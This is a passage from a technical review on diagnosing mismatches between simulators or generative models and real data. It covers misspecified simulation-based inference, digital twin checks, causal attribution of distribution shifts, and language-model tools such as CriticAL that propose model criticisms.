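Simulation-based inference uses simulated data to estimate a model's parameters, and ABC is an early example. Many newer methods train a neural network on pairs of parameter values and simulated data, then give it the real data to obtain a posterior. The network can return a precise answer even if the real data are unlike anything it was trained on. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists three ways this mismatch can arise: the simulator may be unable to represent the real mechanism, the prior may give little weight to the parameters that fit, or the real data may lie outside the range of the training simulations. The posterior can then be biased or too narrow.

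Deistler and colleagues recommend two checks before training the network. The quicker one is to plot summaries of the simulated data and see whether the real values fall within the same range. The more thorough one is to fit a density to the simulated data and see whether the real data have an exceptionally low probability under it.

Plots that show each summary separately can miss combinations of values that the simulator cannot produce. Suppose a simulator draws service times from exponential distributions with means between 1 and 10 minutes. Real times with a mean of 5 minutes and a standard deviation of 8 would pass a check on each summary separately. But the mean and standard deviation of an exponential distribution are always equal, so no setting could produce both values in a large sample.

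Some methods described in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) handle such conflicts by giving each summary its own adjustment, with a prior centred on zero. An adjustment far from zero indicates that the simulator cannot match that summary. The same paper connects these methods to Kennedy and O'Hagan's work, and it is similarly hard with these methods to decide how much of a mismatch to attribute to the parameters.

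*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) acknowledges that the size of the gap between simulated and real data does not determine whether the parameters can be corrected. Its method assumes that the simulator's output is corrupted but that the parameters still mean the same thing in reality. That would be reasonable for the checkout with the missing payment, but not for a simulator with the wrong number of cashiers. *Many Wrongs Make a Right* (2026) points out a related limit of the standard approach in its field, which adds adjustable parameters for known sources of error. This works if some combination of parameter values reproduces the truth, but it does not address errors those parameters cannot represent.

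### Choosing data that can expose a wrong mechanism

*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of wrong models in physics, concludes that no diagnostic can confirm a mechanism, because a model can produce the right distribution through the wrong process. It recommends making the test harder by splitting the data along physically meaningful boundaries, such as different energies or experiments, rather than only at random.

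Cosmologists fit a model to the cosmic microwave background, light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and use it to predict observations of the much later universe. The model's predicted expansion rate disagrees with the rate measured from supernovae and other distance indicators. Researchers still dispute whether the cause is new physics or an error in the measurements.

A similar split would distinguish the two queues. An analyst could tune the model on ordinary days and test it on days with 20% more customers, when the mean time would be 25 minutes under one setting and 7.1 minutes under the other.

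If the model fails and the analyst revises it to fit the busy days, those days become tuning data too. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe a partial safeguard called blind analysis, in which researchers hide the result they want to measure until they finish revising the model. This stops them from steering the revisions towards a result they expect. They may still use some of the same data to choose the model and to make the final estimate, so blinding does not fully replace a separate test set.

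### Reweighting road tests

Developers of self-driving cars have a related problem when they test two versions of their software on public roads. The second version may seem better only because it was tested in easier traffic. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such differences between sets of driving scenarios and adjust for them.

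A neural network reduces each recorded scenario to 64 numbers, and a classifier learns to tell two sets of scenarios apart. If its accuracy is moderately above chance, the method searches for groups of similar scenarios that are more common in one set than in the other. It then reweights those groups in the first set to match their frequency in the second.

With the same software version, the classifier distinguished different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy and different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. Some weeks had more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in or temporary changes to the road. Lu and colleagues used one week's data to estimate the share of uncomfortable scenarios in each of two later weeks. After reweighting, the estimates were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the actual shares.

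These estimates are a better check than the match between the reweighted scenarios would be, because the method chose the weights to produce that match but did not use the later weeks' discomfort rates. However, the regions it found depended heavily on the neural network. With 10 numbers per scenario, they hardly overlapped with the original regions, and with 128 the method found no regions, although the classifier's overall accuracy barely changed.

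Using the method to compare software versions also carries a risk. The 64 numbers partly describe how the test car itself moved, so if a new version brakes more gently, the classifier might treat this as a difference in traffic. Reweighting could then remove part of a real improvement. Lu and colleagues kept the software fixed when they compared weeks and regions, so those comparisons do not measure this risk.

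They used only real road data and left comparisons with simulators to future work. Reweighting could correct a simulator that produces too few cut-ins, but not one that never produces any.

### Checking a digital twin over time

A digital twin is a simulation that runs alongside a real system and receives live data from it, so that managers can try out decisions before making them. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson developed a way to check whether a twin still matches its system. This is difficult because managers make each decision under different conditions and see only one real outcome, so a bad outcome may be due to bad luck.

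Their method simulates each chosen action many times and records the fraction of simulated outcomes at or below the real one. If the real response time is longer than 9,700 of 10,000 simulated ones, the fraction is 0.97. One fraction is little evidence on its own, but if the twin is right, the fractions from many decisions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test can check this even though the decisions differ.

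In artificial experiments, the Anderson–Darling test, which resembles the KS test but gives more weight to the extremes, was the most powerful overall. When the twin's mean was wrong by about a tenth of a standard deviation, it detected the error 20% of the time after 25 decisions and 63% after 100. It needed 10,000 simulations per decision to have roughly the correct false-alarm rate, while 100 were enough for the KS test.

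Rhodes-Leader and Nelson also simulated a fire service that used a twin to decide where to move engines after a major incident. Changes to traffic signals, which the twin did not include, delayed some journeys by up to four minutes. Both tests detected the problem within 40 decisions in 92 of 100 runs. However, testing again after every decision raises the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%, and a real city might take years to have 40 major incidents.

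Analysts also retune many twins as new data arrive. The check remains fair if they use the version of the twin that existed when the managers made each decision, because the outcome could not yet have influenced its parameters. A version later tuned to those outcomes would make the test too lenient again.

In all these experiments, the twin was wrong from the start. If the twin is accurate at first and the system later changes, the early results hide the later errors, which Rhodes-Leader and Nelson say slows detection considerably. They suggest testing only a fixed number of recent decisions. This discards the outdated results but reduces power. A test on the last 25 decisions would still miss an error of a tenth of a standard deviation about 80% of the time.

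## Whether finding a mismatch explains it

In the fire-service experiment, the tests showed that something was wrong with the digital twin but did not identify the cause. A map of the errors could also have shown that the delays occurred on journeys through particular streets. The cause was changes to traffic signals that the twin left out, and the researchers knew this only because they had introduced the changes themselves.

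### Detection, location and explanation

Comparing real and generated data can show that they differ, and in which cases, variables or regions. An explanation is a claim that changing a particular part of the model will remove the mismatch. For example, a comparison might show that a digital twin of a city's traffic underestimates journey times through the centre. One explanation is that the twin leaves out new traffic signals. If so, adding them should make the journey times match, but this explanation may turn out to be false.

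A witness function or a set of classifier weights shows where the real and generated data differ, but not why. Both depend only on the two samples, so models with different faults but the same output give the same result.

Diefenbacher and colleagues list four sources of error in generative models: an architecture that cannot represent the distribution, too little training data, imperfect optimisation and limited numerical precision. They add that the source is often unknown in advance. Suppose 1% of real particle events are of a rare kind that a generator never produces. The cause may be mode collapse, a common failure of generative adversarial networks in which the network learns only some of the clusters in its data. Or the generator may have trained on only 200 events, which would include none of the rare kind 13% of the time. More data would fix a shortage of examples but not necessarily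 mode collapse, and comparing the outputs cannot show which one occurred.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose a real bank serves 100 customers a day for 6 minutes each, and a simulator produces 120 customers who take 5 minutes each. Both give the cashiers 600 minutes of work, so a test on workload shows no mismatch. If the analyst corrects only the service time, the simulated workload rises to 720 minutes, and the correction appears to make the simulator worse.

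A change that removes a mismatch may not be the right one. In the queue example, changing either the arrivals or the cashier could make the simulator match the customers' times, and distinguishing between the two explanations required other data, such as times from busier days.

### A conversation with two simulated speakers

Veyret and colleagues faced this problem in their study of simulated customers. An unrealistic agent could make a conversation unrealistic even if the customer was realistic, so they did not treat whole conversations as a definitive diagnosis of the customer simulator and also tested single messages within real chats.

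Everything before such a message is real, so the agent can't have caused its faults. The best classifier beat chance on the single messages of all seven simulators, so every simulated customer had some faults of its own. But this test doesn't measure how much those faults contributed to the unrealistic conversations. For example, a test of one message can't detect a customer gradually losing track of the problem. Pairing the simulated customers with human agents would address this, because only the customer's side would then be artificial.

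The language model that graded the study's conversations also rated real customers as less coherent than most of the simulated ones. Veyret and colleagues suggest that replacing names and contact details to protect privacy may have introduced contradictions into the real chats, or that the grader may be a poor judge of coherence in technical support. Grading the original chats would help to distinguish these explanations. Under either one, the mismatch would not come from the speakers themselves, so the simulator would not need to change.

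### Checking the parts separately

Comparing a model with held-out data can reveal a difference without suggesting how to extend the model, as Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, point out. They instead test a model's assumptions separately. Their method applies to models that explain the data through hidden variables, for which the model assumes a distribution (the prior):

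1. Draw one set of hidden values that is plausible given the real data, using the posterior.
2. Pool the hidden values that should all have the same distribution according to the model.
3. Test whether the pooled values follow that distribution.
4. Separately, test whether the real data vary around the hidden values as the model assumes.

If the model is right, the hidden values drawn in step 1 follow the prior, because drawing data and then the hidden values behind them gives the same joint distribution as drawing hidden values and then data.

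Seth and colleagues applied this to monthly measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They began with a Gaussian process, assuming only smooth variation, and the hidden values failed the test with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Some of the largest deviations were in waves with a period of about a year, so they added a yearly cycle, and the p-value rose to 0.08. The hidden values for an upward trend were still too large, and adding a long-term trend raised the p-value to 0.55.

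Here the location of each error suggested a specific change, and the fit improved as predicted. But the p-values are probably too lenient, because Seth and colleagues used the same data to centre the priors on the model's settings. They checked later measurements only by eye.

The predicted improvement does not always happen. Seth and colleagues also modelled the movements of six honey bees, first with one pattern of movement and then with three (left turns, right turns and waggling). The change improved the fit for four bees, did not help for one and made the fit worse for another, as measured by the correlations that the model left unexplained. In the two unsuccessful cases, the model had divided the movements into the wrong segments.

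This method needs a model with explicit parts and an algorithm that draws correctly from the posterior. Most weights in an image generator have no stated meaning or distribution to check. Even in a model with explicit parts, the method doesn't separate them completely, because a wrong assumption about how the data vary around the hidden values can distort the estimates of those values.

Analysts can often test part of a simulator by giving it real inputs. For example, they can feed recorded arrivals to the simulated cashiers, as in trace-driven simulation. If the waits are still too short, the simulated arrivals cannot be the only problem. This assumes that the record includes every input that matters and that the inputs would have been the same whatever the simulator did. Customers who leave when they see a long queue violate the second assumption. So do support agents, whose next message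 depends on what the customer has just written, so the single-message test has to stop after one message.

### Tracing a difference to one mechanism

Another approach is to correct one part at a time and repeat the comparison. Suppose 20% of simulated customers have complex business that takes 15 minutes, while 30% of real customers have complex business that takes 25 minutes. Everyone else takes 5 minutes.

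| Share with complex business | Time for complex business | Mean service time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated (20%) | Simulated (15 minutes) | 7 minutes |
| Real (30%) | Simulated (15 minutes) | 8 minutes |
| Simulated (20%) | Real (25 minutes) | 9 minutes |
| Real (30%) | Real (25 minutes) | 11 minutes |

The total error is 4 minutes, but each part's contribution depends on the order of the corrections. Correcting the share adds 1 minute if the analyst does it before correcting the time, and 2 minutes if afterwards.

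*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) deals with this by averaging each part's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. In the example, the share accounts for 1.5 minutes and the time for 2.5. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a mechanism, its conditional distribution given its direct causes, and the method replaces these mechanisms one by one. It can divide up either a change in a mean or the KL divergence between two distributions.

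*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also describes a faster option that replaces the mechanisms in causal order. It would attribute 1 minute to the share and 3 to the time. With ten mechanisms, it requires estimates for only nine combinations of old and new mechanisms, compared with 1,024 for Shapley values. The two methods divide the interaction differently between the parts, and a developer may learn more from the table.

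These methods compare two data sets, one of which can come from a simulator. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. A variable with no causes in the graph may change and affect others through mechanisms that stay the same, or a mechanism may change. A broken data-processing step counts as a changed mechanism, so the method can also reveal artefacts if the graph includes that step. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies Shapley values to changes in a model's performance and shows that they attribute none of the change to a mechanism that is the same in both data sets.

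But this guarantee depends on the graph. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) states that the standard method assumes the graph is correct. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves that a hidden common cause can make an unchanged mechanism look different.

For example, suppose 40% of older customers and 10% of younger ones have complex business, which takes 30 minutes for older customers and 20 for younger ones. A simulator reproduces these figures correctly, but only 20% of its customers are older, compared with 50% in reality. Older customers then make up 50% of its complex cases instead of 80%, so complex cases take an average of 25 minutes in the simulator and 28 in reality. An analyst who had not recorded ages would blame the service times, although the only error is the mix of ages.

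### CriticAL and its successor

Proposing explanations usually takes expertise, and researchers have begun to automate it. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, combine a language model with significance tests:

1. The language model reads a description of the data and the code of the model under test, but not the data themselves. It writes short programs that compute statistics likely to expose a fault.
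2. The system computes each statistic on the real data and on many data sets generated by the fitted model.
3. It keeps the statistics that differ significantly, after correcting for the number of tests.
4. The language model explains each difference in words for whoever will revise the model.

In one experiment, artificial radon levels depended on local uranium and on the floor of the house, but the model under test left out the floor. The data also included two irrelevant variables, county and soil. Of 20 criticisms, five were significant, and four of these correctly named the floor. The fifth was correct that the model did not reproduce the range of radon levels, but it did not identify the cause. A simpler critic, which looked directly at the data and predictions, often led a second language model to add every available variable.

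Li and colleagues also tested CriticAL on data from correct and deliberately wrong models. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen significance level, and it detected more faults than tests on the mean and variance did. But these results concern only whether a difference exists. The p-value applies to the statistic, not to what the language model writes about it. In one criticism, the language model cited a p-value of 0.0019 for how much radon levels varied across floors, and suggested that the model being tested was wrong to assume the same effect of floor in every county. More variable measurements on one floor could also produce such a difference.

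Testing whether a revision works is more informative. Li and colleagues applied CriticAL to 36 pairs of real data sets and published models, and a language model used the criticisms to revise the models. In 82% of cases, the best revision predicted the data better than the original by more than two standard errors. CriticAL led to clearly better models for 53% of data sets, compared with 29% for a critic given only the model's code. Language models can therefore sometimes find a better model without test results showing what is wrong with the old one.

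*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that develops models of how people think and also collects new data. A critic adapted from CriticAL looks for faults in the best current model, and other agents propose replacements. The system then chooses questions on which the competing models disagree and asks people online to answer them.

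To check whether the system could find a known answer, Prystawski and colleagues generated responses from a published model and hid that model from the system. The models it discovered came closer to the hidden model's predictions than the best of the other published models did. This does not guarantee that the discovered models worked the same way as the hidden one.

Prystawski and colleagues also used the system to model how people work out which object a speaker means. In a follow-up experiment with 1,108 participants, two of the system's three best models predicted the answers significantly better than the best model it had started with. When the researchers removed mechanisms one at a time from the best of the three, the first five removals made almost no difference. One of those five mechanisms depended on whether a picture was in colour or black and white, although none of the pictures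 was in black and white. The model's good predictions therefore did not show that every part of it was necessary. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that the system's models may fit better than models made by people and still not satisfy psychologists as explanations.

### Describing differences in words

Other systems compare two data sets without seeing a model's code. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) set the task of finding a statement that is true more often of one set of texts than of another. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also told the system what the user wanted to know. One language model read a few texts and proposed differences, and another checked them against many more texts.

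The test used 300 artificial problems in which the texts differed in one relevant way and one more obvious but irrelevant way. With GPT-4 proposing the differences, the system identified the relevant difference in 27% of problems, compared with 15% when it was not given the goal and 8% when it skipped the check.

On real texts, the automatic check tended to exaggerate differences. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The automatic check put the difference at 38 percentage points, while human raters put it at 16.

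Even a true description of a mismatch only identifies where the data differ, without explaining why. Zhong and colleagues found that women mentioned children or family more often than men when describing happy moments. They warn that this doesn't show family matters more to women, who might mention people of all kinds more often.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a similar method for comparing language models, as a baseline for its own. A language model lists the differences between pairs of responses, then summarises or groups those differences.

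*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to images of road users and other objects. In each of three rounds, a model that processes both images and text receives 20 images from each set and proposes ten differences. A second model ranks the proposals using all the images. The top-ranked description was right 73% of the time for images from the web and 56% for labelled images from driving data.

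Accuracy on the driving images held up until about half of the images were unrelated to the difference, then fell quickly. No method was reliable for very rare differences, which can matter a lot on the road. Ambulances, for instance, make up 42 of the 784,444 labelled vehicles in one of the data sets.

Truetsch and colleagues also tried a faster method, in which one model proposes and ranks the differences in a single step from 100 images per set. When they shuffled the two sets together completely, so that no real difference remained, this method still reported the original difference in 35% of cases. It had apparently detected two kinds of image and wrongly assigned one to each set. The two-step methods almost never made this mistake, because their ranking step compares averages over the full sets.

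Finally, the researchers compared pictures of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. They supported all of the top eight descriptions with the data set's labels or outside sources. Five, including "people wearing work vests", reflected a single cause, more construction near roads in Singapore. The researchers recognised this cause themselves from the list of separate differences.

### When a location is enough

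Many users do not need to know what caused a mismatch. A developer choosing between five finished generators can rank them without knowing why four are worse. A manager who monitors a digital twin can stop relying on it when it fails a test. An engineer who learns that construction workers are more common in Singapore can check that a car recognises them, whatever the reason. Finding a cause may require retraining a model several times or running new experiments, and the answer might not change any of these decisions.

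Reweighting does not require an explanation of the mismatch either. If a classifier has learned the right weights, applying them corrects the proportions of generated events whether the error came from the training data, the architecture or the optimisation.

However, the weights may stop working when conditions change. In the simulated bank with too few older customers, weights based on the type of business and the service time would reproduce the real mix of visits. If the bank used the simulator to plan a branch near a university, where only 10% of customers were older, the same weights would produce too many long visits. An analyst who knew that the original error was in the mix of ages could set the share of older customers to 10% and leave out the weights.
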